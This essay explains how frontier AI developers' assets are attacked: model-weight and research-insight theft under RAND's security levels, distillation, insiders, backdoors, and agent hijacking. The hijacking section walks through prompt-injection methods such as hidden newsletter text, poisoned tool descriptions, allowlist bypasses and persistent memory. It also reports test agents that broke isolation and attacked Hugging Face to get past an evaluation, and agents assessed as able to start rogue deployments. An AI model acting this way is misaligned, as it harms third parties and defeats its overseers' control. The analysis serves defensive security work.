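# Security of AGI development: which attacks matter most as AI models become more capable

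## What an AI developer has to protect, and how capability changes the threats

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable AI models and are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Like any large technology company, each has to protect its trade secrets, customer records and offices. Its finished product is a single file that a thief could copy, and some of its most valuable research could be explained in a short conversation. More and more of its work also passes through AI agents that hold real passwords and act with little supervision. The damage from losing control of any of these depends on how capable the models are.

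### What there is to attack

The best-known target is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company. They are valuable mostly because training a model costs far more than using it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while using a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Those prices are old, and the most powerful models now take billions of dollars of investment, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), citing the Financial Times. A thief would avoid that expense and could also run the model without the safeguards that the developer applies when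 it sells access.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that make a model better or cheaper to train. The examples in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) include new model designs, ways of cleaning training data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and tricks that make it run faster. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

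Insights are harder to protect than weights. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes and can stay on a few guarded servers. An insight may fit in a few lines of pseudocode, appear in documents and chat channels, and be known to everyone who worked on it. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. A stolen insight is useful only to someone with chips, data and engineers, but it can improve every model they go on to build.

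Developers scrape much of their training data from public sources or buy it from brokers, so they never had exclusive control of it, and theft is a smaller concern than what someone else may have put in it. Code is more private, though sometimes only slightly. OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their job, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. OpenAI replied that it keeps its weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict access controls.

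Computing power is a target too. An intruder who controls a developer's chips can run a model on them without copying it elsewhere, and one who disables the chips can halt a training run.

Finally, a developer has to protect its agents, which are AI models that act through tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. Developers sell some agents to customers and use others in-house to write code and run experiments. An agent needs privileges to be useful. The security researcher Eric Rescorla lists passwords, credit cards and the files on a user's computer among the things people hand over (Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*). Anyone who takes control of an agent can use everything it has been given access to.

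### Theft, tampering and misuse of access

Theft is a loss of secrecy. Between May 2022 and April 2023, a Google software engineer, Linwei Ding, copied more than two thousand confidential pages about the chips, networks and software of Google's AI supercomputers to a personal cloud account. During that time, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was founding another. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Ding took knowledge of how to build the machines that train AI models, but no model weights.

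Tampering is a loss of integrity, in which the owner still has the asset but can no longer trust it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo gives a hypothetical example in which a foreign state plants backdoors (hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present) in American AI systems and leaves them unused until a war. Nevo points out that the backdoors would not hurt the developer's profits in peacetime, which gives it only a weak commercial reason to look for them.

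Misuse of access means exploiting access that the developer deliberately provides. Anyone with an account can question a model, collect the answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. Many developers distill their own models, but in September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six China-based firms had used distillation on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Such campaigns are hard to distinguish from ordinary use. One that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese company Moonshot AI involved over 3 million exchanges, as Rescorla notes, at a time when a large provider might serve 2 billion queries a day.

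These categories overlap. Distillation starts as misuse of access and results in a loss of secrecy, and RAND lists it among 38 ways of getting at a model's weights. Hijacking an agent is also misuse of access, because the attacker uses the email account through an agent that already has the password instead of breaking in.

### Who attacks

Criminals mostly want money, and rivals want a competitor's capabilities without paying to develop them. States may want either, or the means to spy and sabotage, and they have by far the most resources. RAND cites a remark by the then director of the FBI implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Any count of public incidents therefore understates what states do, and nobody outside the intelligence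 agencies can say by how much.

Insiders worry security specialists out of proportion to their numbers, because they are already past most defences. RAND's experts, who disagreed on much else, generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. In late September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room and covered with toilet paper. Federal agents arrested one of the company's engineers in October, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The engineer has been charged but not convicted. The Indian Express reported that a court filing describes regular contact between the engineer and a Saudi royal who was recruiting for a new AI venture. If that is right, the case resembles Ding's in that one person is the insider,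 the would-be rival and the link to a foreign country.

The remaining attacker is the AI itself. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents it meant to keep isolated from one another. The independent evaluator METR (2026) established that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were trying to get past a hacking evaluation, and the attack lasted six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had not intended to release, so withholding a model from the public did not, in this case, protect the public from it.

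### How an agent works

An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program around it, which Rescorla calls the agent wrapper. The two pass text back and forth in a loop:

1. Read: the wrapper sends the model the user's request, together with a list of the available tools and a description of each.
2. Decide: the model determines whether it needs a tool to fulfil the request.
3. Call a tool: if it does, the model produces a specially structured piece of text that names the tool, and the wrapper runs it.
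4. Read the result: the wrapper gives the tool's output to the model, usually without notifying the user, and the process returns to step 2.

The loop ends when the model produces a normal reply. Suppose a user asks for a meeting with Alice and Bob. The model calls a tool that checks their calendars, reads the free times, calls another tool that creates the invitation, and then tells the user the meeting is set.

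The model only produces text, and the wrapper turns some of that text into actions, such as changing the calendar. Bad output can therefore result in a false statement in a chat window or a wrongly deleted file, depending on where it goes. Rescorla mentions a Meta employee working on AI safety whose agent tried to delete all her messages, though no attacker was involved.

Attackers can exploit step 4. Whatever the tool fetched, such as a web page or a stranger's email, enters the model as text alongside the user's instructions, and an attacker can hide instructions in it (prompt injection). Testing gives only limited reassurance because a model's behavior, unlike that of conventional software, isn't set by rules that programmers wrote. A model may give different responses to the same input, and nobody can reliably predict its response to a new one.

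### What growing capability changes

More capable models alter this picture in four ways.

AI developers become more valuable targets as their models become more capable. In their 2025 talk *The AI Security Landscape*, Lahav and Nevo argued that once AI becomes a matter of national security, the states most capable of hacking will go after it, and that the leading developers are "essentially startups" whose products have to stay connected to the internet. They also said that a thief can remove many safeguards from a stolen model fairly easily, so work on making a model safe depends on keeping its weights secure. Developers' unpublished research is now valuable too. In December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, although US authorities described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread. A spy agency would therefore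 have reason to read a developer's unpublished mathematics even if it had no interest in building AI. If the assessments that ProtoThema describes are accurate, defences have not kept up, since OpenAI and Anthropic remain vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states even though they can withstand conventional cyberattacks.

As models become more capable, agents read more untrusted material and hold more permissions, because people delegate more to an agent that works well and adding a tool requires only a description of what it does, with no change to the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded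 against every model. This is good evidence that none of the 13 was immune, but weaker evidence about everyday risk, since few agents face hundreds of determined attackers.

AI also helps attackers. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. From there they reached some internal systems, including the company's large code repository. They reported this to OpenAI. The repository's size and disorder may once have deterred intruders, The Indian Express noted, but an AI agent can sift through it. Such help matters most to attackers who lack skill or staff, and Nevo expects it to strengthen adversaries with few resources. Insiders can use AI too. The engineer in the recorder case allegedly used OpenAI's internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers.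 Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, and whether attackers or defenders gain more is disputed.

Finally, models become able to take harmful steps that nobody asked for. Earlier models misbehaved too, but a chatbot that malfunctions can do little beyond writing nonsense. In February and March 2026, METR examined the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to see whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but that they could not have made it robust against serious efforts to shut it down. It also concluded that this robustness would probably grow substantially within months. The exercise was not an audit, since the companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without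 anyone announcing it. The Hugging Face attack came four months later.

Most people who work on these problems agree that all of the dangers are real, but they disagree about which to address first. The order matters because money, engineers and researchers' patience are limited. Some put the theft of weights and research secrets first, because a developer cannot recall a stolen model. Others start with the hijacking of agents, which requires no break-in and has worked against every model in a large public test. A third group puts tampering first, because a corrupted model carries its hidden fault into every system that depends on it. Still others see the developer's own AI agents as the main threat, because they already have the access that an outsider would need to gain.

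## The case that theft of model weights and research secrets matters most

Training GPT-4 took an estimated several thousand GPU-years (one GPU-year is the work of one AI chip for a year) and produced a file of model weights. Anyone who copies such a file has the product of the whole training run, and still has it after the developer changes every password. Most other breaches stop getting worse once the victim finds them. This difference is the main reason some security specialists rank theft above every other attack.

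Model weights have already leaked on a small scale. RAND (2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's language model LLaMA leaked online in early 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4 in performance. Neither company could undo the leak, which is good evidence that such losses are permanent. But because neither leak led to a disaster, the cases are poor evidence that such losses are dangerous.

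A thief also escapes the developer's controls, because much of what stops customers from misusing a commercial model is separate software that checks requests and answers on the developer's servers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about one of the company's risk reports, gives an example. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only because of its hacking skills. Fable 5 has the same weights and differs only in having more classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5's hacking skills without the extra classifiers.

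Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early version of the argument in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner conceded that a copy of GPT-4 would do little for China, but worried about the theft of a later model that could do AI research itself. Even a state that had been far behind could use such a model to build a better one, and the developer's lead would vanish. Aschenbrenner argued that the lead matters for safety as well as for power, because a lead of a year or two, unlike one of a month or two, gives a country time to make its systems safe.

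Aschenbrenner thought that research secrets needed protection even sooner than weights, because the weights that mattered were still some years away but researchers were already working out how to produce them. By his estimate, keeping those methods secret could be worth ten to a hundred times more computing power, while American export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' costs perhaps threefold. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, though probably only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. He took some hope from quantitative trading firms, which mostly keep their secrets even though an employee could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation.

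Strict security slows research, which is one reason developers resist it. Aschenbrenner argued that a 10 percent slowdown would hurt a single company against its rivals, but that if every American lab accepted it, the country would keep most of its lead instead of losing it to theft.

Aschenbrenner also forecast in the essay that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and nobody outside the intelligence services can say whether he was right, because a rival that catches up may have either stolen the methods or invented them. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading American models on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this at least partly to algorithmic innovations.

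### How RAND assesses the theft of weights

Aschenbrenner listed many things that spies and state hackers had already done, such as breaking into iPhones with only a phone number and slipping malicious code into software updates. He recommended RAND's report as the best public resource on what it would take to keep such attackers out. For that report, Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They also searched the literature for attack vectors, meaning single techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. They included a vector if someone had demonstrably used it in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified to real uses that had never become public.

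This produced 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials such as passwords, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a poorly protected copy. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and placing a spy among the job applicants. Money spent defending against one category does little to stop the others, since even flawless software doesn't prevent an employee from taking a bribe.

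RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* then sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and estimates how well each class could carry out each attack. The table lists the classes, with the estimates for two of the attacks.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget (up to) | Chance of exploiting one zero-day | Chance of exploiting zero-days at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
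| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 | Up to 20% | Up to 20% |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | 20–40% | Up to 20% |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months | $1 million | 60–80% | 20–40% |
| OC4 | Leading state group on a standard operation | 100 people, a year | $10 million | Over 80% | 60–80% |
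| OC5 | Top state on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | Over 80% | Over 80% |

Insiders don't fit the table well. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and staff than a syndicate but already has access. RAND groups the two because defending against them costs about the same. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

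A zero-day is a software flaw that the developer doesn't know about, so no patch exists. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, used at least four. Brokers sell individual zero-days for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, according to RAND. An OC2 attacker could spend its entire budget on one of the cheapest, which helps explain why the estimate rises so steeply from OC2 to OC3. In an earlier RAND study, the median time between an attacker discovering a zero-day and an outsider detecting it was five years.

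These percentages estimate the chance that an attack on an average technology company with basic security would bring the thief closer to the weights. A score of 60 to 80 percent for a criminal syndicate therefore doesn't mean it has that chance of stealing a model. A low score doesn't mean the weights are safe, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, ten attempts have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

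Chinese law requires people who find zero-days, flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, to report them to the state before they tell the maker, so RAND expects the Chinese government to know about most zero-days reported from China before anyone fixes them. A company can survive an attacker with one or two zero-days if it has a second barrier behind the first and a monitoring system that detects the intruder. An attacker with fifty can defeat the monitoring and the second barrier as well. RAND therefore asks for more independent layers of security as the attacker gets stronger: two at the third security level, four at the fourth and eight at the fifth.

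### What the security levels require

Each security level (SL1 to SL5) corresponds to a class of attacker. SL3, for example, describes a system that can probably stop an OC3 operation. RAND first placed each control at the lowest level whose attackers had more than a 20 percent chance of succeeding with the attack it counters, then consulted experts over several rounds. Each level also includes the controls from all lower levels.

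SL2 means applying good ordinary security practice everywhere. The company keeps its weights on servers and never on laptops, stores the encryption keys in a dedicated system, and logs every sensitive interaction. Staff who handle sensitive systems log in with physical security keys, which resist phishing. Guards admit only authorised people to the data centre. Outside specialists test the defences, and the company pays people who report flaws. The threat model at this level doesn't include an employee who decides to steal the weights, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a company that has reached SL2.

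SL5 requires a company to keep its model weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except where it is using them to serve customers. Nobody may go near the weights unsupervised. The company must make its own software and hardware or get them from an extremely reliable source. The model must take the same time to produce every answer, because variations in timing can reveal information. There can be no way to recover a lost encryption key, since a thief could use the recovery system too. If a critical system fails, engineers may not plug in an outside device to repair it. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5, partly because a commercial model has to be online.

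One SL4 control is hardware that limits how fast data can leave. Frontier models fill terabytes, so this makes copying them slow. At one megabyte per second, copying a single terabyte would take more than eleven days, and someone might notice in that time. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this control. Some thought it extremely useful, with hardly any effect on legitimate use, while others thought it ineffective and harmful.

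The experts agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some held that SL3 was enough to stop anyone, while others held that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or impractical. They overwhelmingly saw confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is working on it, as the next step, though it was not ready for production in 2024.

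### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Capping outgoing data does not stop the theft of ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to algorithmic insights in July 2026, after consulting 20 experts. They kept 38 attack vectors from the study of weights and added six: former employees, elicitation (drawing a secret out of an employee in conversation), surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later reveals secrets.

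In elicitation, a researcher might meet a friendly stranger at a conference dinner who seems to be working on the same problem. The stranger asks which approaches are worth trying but never asks for a secret. Even learning what failed can help a rival. This requires no break-in, and the researcher may not realize that anything happened. Researchers are easy targets because their profession values openness and because they often don't know which details their employer considers secret.

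Hidden microphones are another inexpensive way to steal small amounts of information. In 2004, Australian intelligence officers posing as aid workers bugged East Timor's cabinet room during negotiations over oil. The audio recorder that OpenAI staff found behind a conference-room television came to light about two months after Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their report. A recording of a single meeting can be enough to steal a research insight, but it is at most one step in a long operation to steal model weights.

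Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect, and some of the most important ideas are also among the shortest. A company therefore can't count on being able to guard its most valuable ideas most closely. The study's experts thought that even amateurs, not only states, could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and tampered open-source software, in attacks that depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

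Many people need the ideas for their work, so a company can't lock them all in one place, but it can limit how much any one person, laptop or chat channel holds. This is called compartmentalization, and it is the central principle of ISL2 through ISL5, the upper four of the five insight security levels. It reduces the loss from any single leak and the number of people who know enough to rebuild the whole system.

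In one illustration, an imaginary company's training team has found a recipe that greatly reduces the computing power a model needs. Dr. Chen, who works on training data, has to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

- **No protection:** a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and Chen downloads it to a laptop.
- **ISL1:** the company has encrypted communications and secure logins, but any employee can open the training team's files. Chen reads the full recipe there, and so could anyone who stole a single employee's login.
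- **ISL2:** Chen has no access to those files. Her manager asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of what she needs.
- **ISL3:** each compartment has a codeword and its own confidentiality agreement. A cleared researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, sends it through a logged channel, and triggers an alert because these two compartments have never exchanged anything before.

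From ISL2 upwards, Chen gets her question answered without being given the recipe. At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and the operating system tracks copies of sensitive files. At ISL5, people in the most sensitive compartments work in only one compartment and need a formal review to move to another.

Good research often combines ideas from different areas, which walls between teams prevent. Weight security has less of this problem, since most people can use a model without being able to copy it. AI assistants make the walls harder to maintain, because an assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may answer one team's question with another team's secrets. This risk worries security staff at frontier developers. A company could reasonably aim for a higher level of security for its weights than for its research insights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give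 the example of SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights.

### What developers say they can withstand

Aschenbrenner thought Google DeepMind's security was perhaps the best of any AI lab, but he reported that in 2024 the company rated itself at level 0 on its own security scale, which runs from 0 to 4. By his reading, a lab would need about level 1.5 to stop well-resourced criminals and level 3 to stop North Korea. Even level 4 would give it only a chance against the strongest states.

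Anthropic made a more definite commitment in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections it calls ASL-3. The security part of ASL-3 aims to protect the weights against most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically and sophisticated insiders, such as people who can access the systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 is supposed to prevent theft even by a senior researcher, so Anthropic promised less protection against insiders than SL3 requires.

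More capable models get more protection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists controls against weight theft among the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. The older and weaker Claude Sonnet 4 had only the less extensive ASL-2 protections. This fits Aschenbrenner's view that the case for guarding weights grows stronger as models become more capable. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's offline monitoring of its staff, which reviews activity after the fact, still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters.

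These statements agree with the outside assessment that OpenAI and Anthropic can withstand conventional attacks but not a technically advanced state. They also agree with RAND's 2024 judgement that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The people who rank theft first are therefore probably right on the narrower point that the strongest attackers could steal a frontier model.

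### Does feasible mean most important?

Ranking attacks requires estimating the expected harm from each, which depends on how likely someone is to try it, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage success would do. RAND's scores mainly cover the chance of success, for one step at a time, and only for theft. Nevo and colleagues excluded data poisoning and most prompt injection because neither is a likely step in stealing weights, so nobody can use their figures to show that theft is worse than tampering or the hijacking of agents.

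RAND concentrated on weights because they combine everything that goes into a model (the computing power, the data and the research) and because they are easier to protect than a model's design or its training data. Ease of protection is a sensible reason to start with weights, but it has no bearing on whether theft does the most damage.

The scores are expert judgement. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and because some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, RAND describes the results as a rough centre of opinion, not a true average. The experts agreed much less about strong attackers than about weak ones, which is a problem for the theft argument because it is mostly about strong attackers. RAND also warned that the scores may be too low, since the best state operations stay secret. That may well be true and is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that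 the scores are too low.

The scores are also getting old. RAND's date from 2024, and the workshop on insights took place in May 2025. Both define attackers by team size and budget, and AI has changed what a team of a given size can do. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) reports that the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals has collapsed. If that is right, some attackers with an OC2 budget can now do what once took an OC3 team, and a company that built its defences for OC2 has less protection than it thinks. This makes theft more likely, but it does the same for every other attack that involves breaking in.

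Both RAND teams qualified their claims. RAND wrote that the security levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required", and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework conditional. A company can look up what it would probably take to keep a particular secret from a particular class of attacker, but it has to decide for itself whether the secret is worth that effort.

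Anthropic doesn't single out theft in its own documents either. The four catastrophic risks in its February report are sabotage by AI models, automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons production. The report treats theft as a way for someone to bring about one of these. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) included the theft of a model's weights and their malicious modification in the same clause of its definition of a "critical safety incident".

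The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts that in the spring of 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's systems and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models, which they could reach for about two weeks without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. They

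 got past an important safeguard without stealing any weights. But Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it couldn't have done if they had copied the weights.

The strongest reason to put theft first is thus that it cannot be undone. This matters most when the model could do great harm in the wrong hands for years and the likely thief has the chips to run it. It matters less when rivals will match the model within months, because what was stolen would soon have been worth little anyway.

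## The case that hijacking of AI agents matters most

An attacker can sometimes hijack an agent just by writing something it will later read, such as an email or a comment on a software project, whereas stealing a model requires getting past the developer's defences. The attacker can then use whatever passwords and permissions the agent already has. This is the main argument for putting hijacking first, and it gets stronger as people give their agents more to do.

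Security practitioners rank hijacking first, at least for ordinary software. In August 2026, practitioners working with the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, named prompt injection the top risk of applications built on language models for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The ranking covers products that use language models, not the companies that train them. A company building AGI has other things to lose, so hijacking belongs at the top of its list only if its agents can reach those things.

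### A planted instruction, step by step

Suppose a woman's AI assistant can read and send email, and a sandwich shop sends her a newsletter. The newsletter contains a request for AI assistants to recommend the shop, written in white text on a white background below the lunch menu.

1. The user asks the assistant to summarise her unread email.
2. The model calls the mail tool, and the wrapper (the ordinary program around the model) fetches three messages, including the newsletter.
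3. The wrapper adds the text of all three to the model's input, after the user's request.
4. The model generates its reply from all of that input, in which the shop's sentence is one more request in plain English.
5. The user gets an accurate summary of her email that ends by recommending a sandwich shop.

An ordinary mail program would have kept data and commands apart at step 3. It also loads the newsletter, but its code only displays, searches or stores the text and cannot act on what the words mean. The assistant's usefulness depends on its ability to do so.

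This assistant can also send email, so a different sentence in the newsletter might have made it forward private messages to a stranger. Everything up to step 4 would have been the same.

The user is the victim of a prompt injection, unlike in jailbreaking, where the user tries to talk a model out of its own rules. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complains that developers who confuse the two tend to ignore injection because they think the worst outcome is a chatbot that embarrasses the company that made it.

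### Why a language model has no firm boundary

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, one of the best-known attacks on websites (SQL is a language for querying databases). A carelessly written website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor can change the command by typing a fragment of SQL instead of a name. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which is a command written in advance with a blank in it. The program passes the visitor's text separately to fill the blank, so the database cannot treat any of it as an instruction.

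Prompt injection may never be fixed the way SQL injection was, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A database already treats commands and stored values differently, and parameterised queries only enforce that difference. A language model predicts the next token from one long sequence of tokens, so it has no such difference to enforce.

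Developers label the parts of that sequence with markers that show where the system's instructions, the user's request or the model's own reasoning begins, and they train the model to give some parts more weight than others. An experiment that Willison (2026) describes suggests that this training is unreliable. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models rely more on the style of a passage than on its label to tell what kind of text it is. When they reworded attack text so that it sounded less like the part of the input it was imitating but meant the same thing to a human reader, the average success rate fell from 61 percent to 10 percent. An attacker can therefore exploit a model's reliance on style without being able to forge the label.

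David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", an old term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into misusing its access. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but if they cannot fix a language model, they have to assume that someone will sometimes fool it, limit what it can do when that happens, and keep it out of jobs where the remaining risk is too high. David C worries that they will learn this slowly. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases, and it took a decade of data leaks to bring about safer defaults.

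### Attacks through an agent's tools

Outside text reaches a model through tool descriptions as well as web pages and emails. The maker of a tool writes its description, which the wrapper sends along with the user's request, and few users read it. Someone who hides an instruction in the description of a weather tool may be able to change how the agent uses its email tool, even if nobody asks about the weather. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets users combine tools from different makers, so the same agent may have access to a stranger's free add-on and a company's customer database.

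A malicious tool can leak data without fooling the model, even when the model does exactly what its user asked. The package postmark-mcp, which let agents send email, went through fifteen clean versions before someone added a single line of code that leaked data. A company that inspected any of those fifteen versions would have found nothing wrong. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), which summarises an OWASP review from June 2026, reports that researchers consider the package the first malicious MCP server (a program that supplies tools to agents) found in the wild.

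Attackers can also misuse commands that the user has already approved. Coding agents run commands on a programmer's computer, and many products keep a list of commands that can run without approval each time, because approving every one is tiresome. The security firm PromptArmor got around such a list in Snowflake's Cortex agent. A user asked the agent to review a code repository whose introductory file contained a planted instruction. The agent then ran a command that began with an approved, harmless program for displaying files, but a second command nested inside it downloaded and ran the attacker's software. Snowflake has since fixed this. In the code editor Cursor, an attacker could tamper with the environment commands run in, so that even a routine approved command ran the attacker's code. Help Net Security points out that Cursor's list made this attack easier, because the necessary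 commands were already approved.

Lists of approved websites can fail in the same way. By default, Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent could contact only certain domains, including Anthropic's own. PromptArmor showed that a planted instruction could make the agent upload a user's files to an Anthropic account that the attacker controlled.

Some injected instructions remain after the conversation ends. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) warns that these notes can carry compromised information between sessions. An injected instruction saved in the notes comes back whenever the agent loads them, even after the user has deleted the email that contained it. In an SC Media article (2026), the security firm Sophos therefore advises companies to log every change to an agent's memory as a security event.

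Ordinary documents can play the same role. In July 2026 Håkon Måløy described hidden instructions that spread between Microsoft Word documents. When someone uses an infected document as source material, the Copilot assistant may copy the instructions into the new document it is drafting, which can then infect others. Microsoft had 144 days to work on the problem before Måløy published, but Willison reports that no fix yet covers the whole class of attack.

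### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's best-known advice is a rule about which abilities an agent should not combine. Under what he calls the "lethal trifecta", an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has all three of the following:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to communicate with the outside world.

An attacker can use an AI agent to steal private data if the agent reads text the attacker has planted, has access to the data, and can send it out. The planted text tells the agent what to fetch and where to send it. If any one of these three conditions is missing, this kind of theft fails.

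The third ability is easy to overlook. An agent that cannot send email may still be able to leak stolen text by loading an image from a website, because the image's address can contain the text. Showing the user a link to click may also be enough. A single tool can supply all three abilities. In 2025 researchers reported this problem in GitHub's MCP server, which could read public bug reports that anyone can write, read private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

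Companies usually respond by blocking the ways data can leave, which tends to reduce an agent's usefulness the least. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Planted instructions can still reach the model. Willison (2026) approves of the setting because its limits are fixed rules in ordinary software, which planted instructions can't override however they are worded.

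Such rules can still have gaps. Anthropic let Claude's web tool open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul exploited the third option with a website that had a separate link for each letter of the alphabet. By following one link after another, Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer to the site's owner. Anthropic has since removed that option.

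Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea beyond data theft. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: [A] it processes untrustworthy input, [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and [C] it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, usually by a person who approves its actions. Meta's example is an email assistant, which could give up any one of the three.

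| Property given up | How the email assistant would work | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| [A] Untrustworthy input | It reads email only from trusted senders | Help with everyone else's email |
| [B] Sensitive access | It runs in a test environment without the real inbox | Nearly everything that makes it useful |
| [C] Free action | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Speed |

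Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule but objected to one of the pairs, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers every system that matters, so an agent without [B] would work in a sandbox, cut off from anything important. Meta also relabelled the pairs in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection only for people who know which of their systems matter and what is connected to them.

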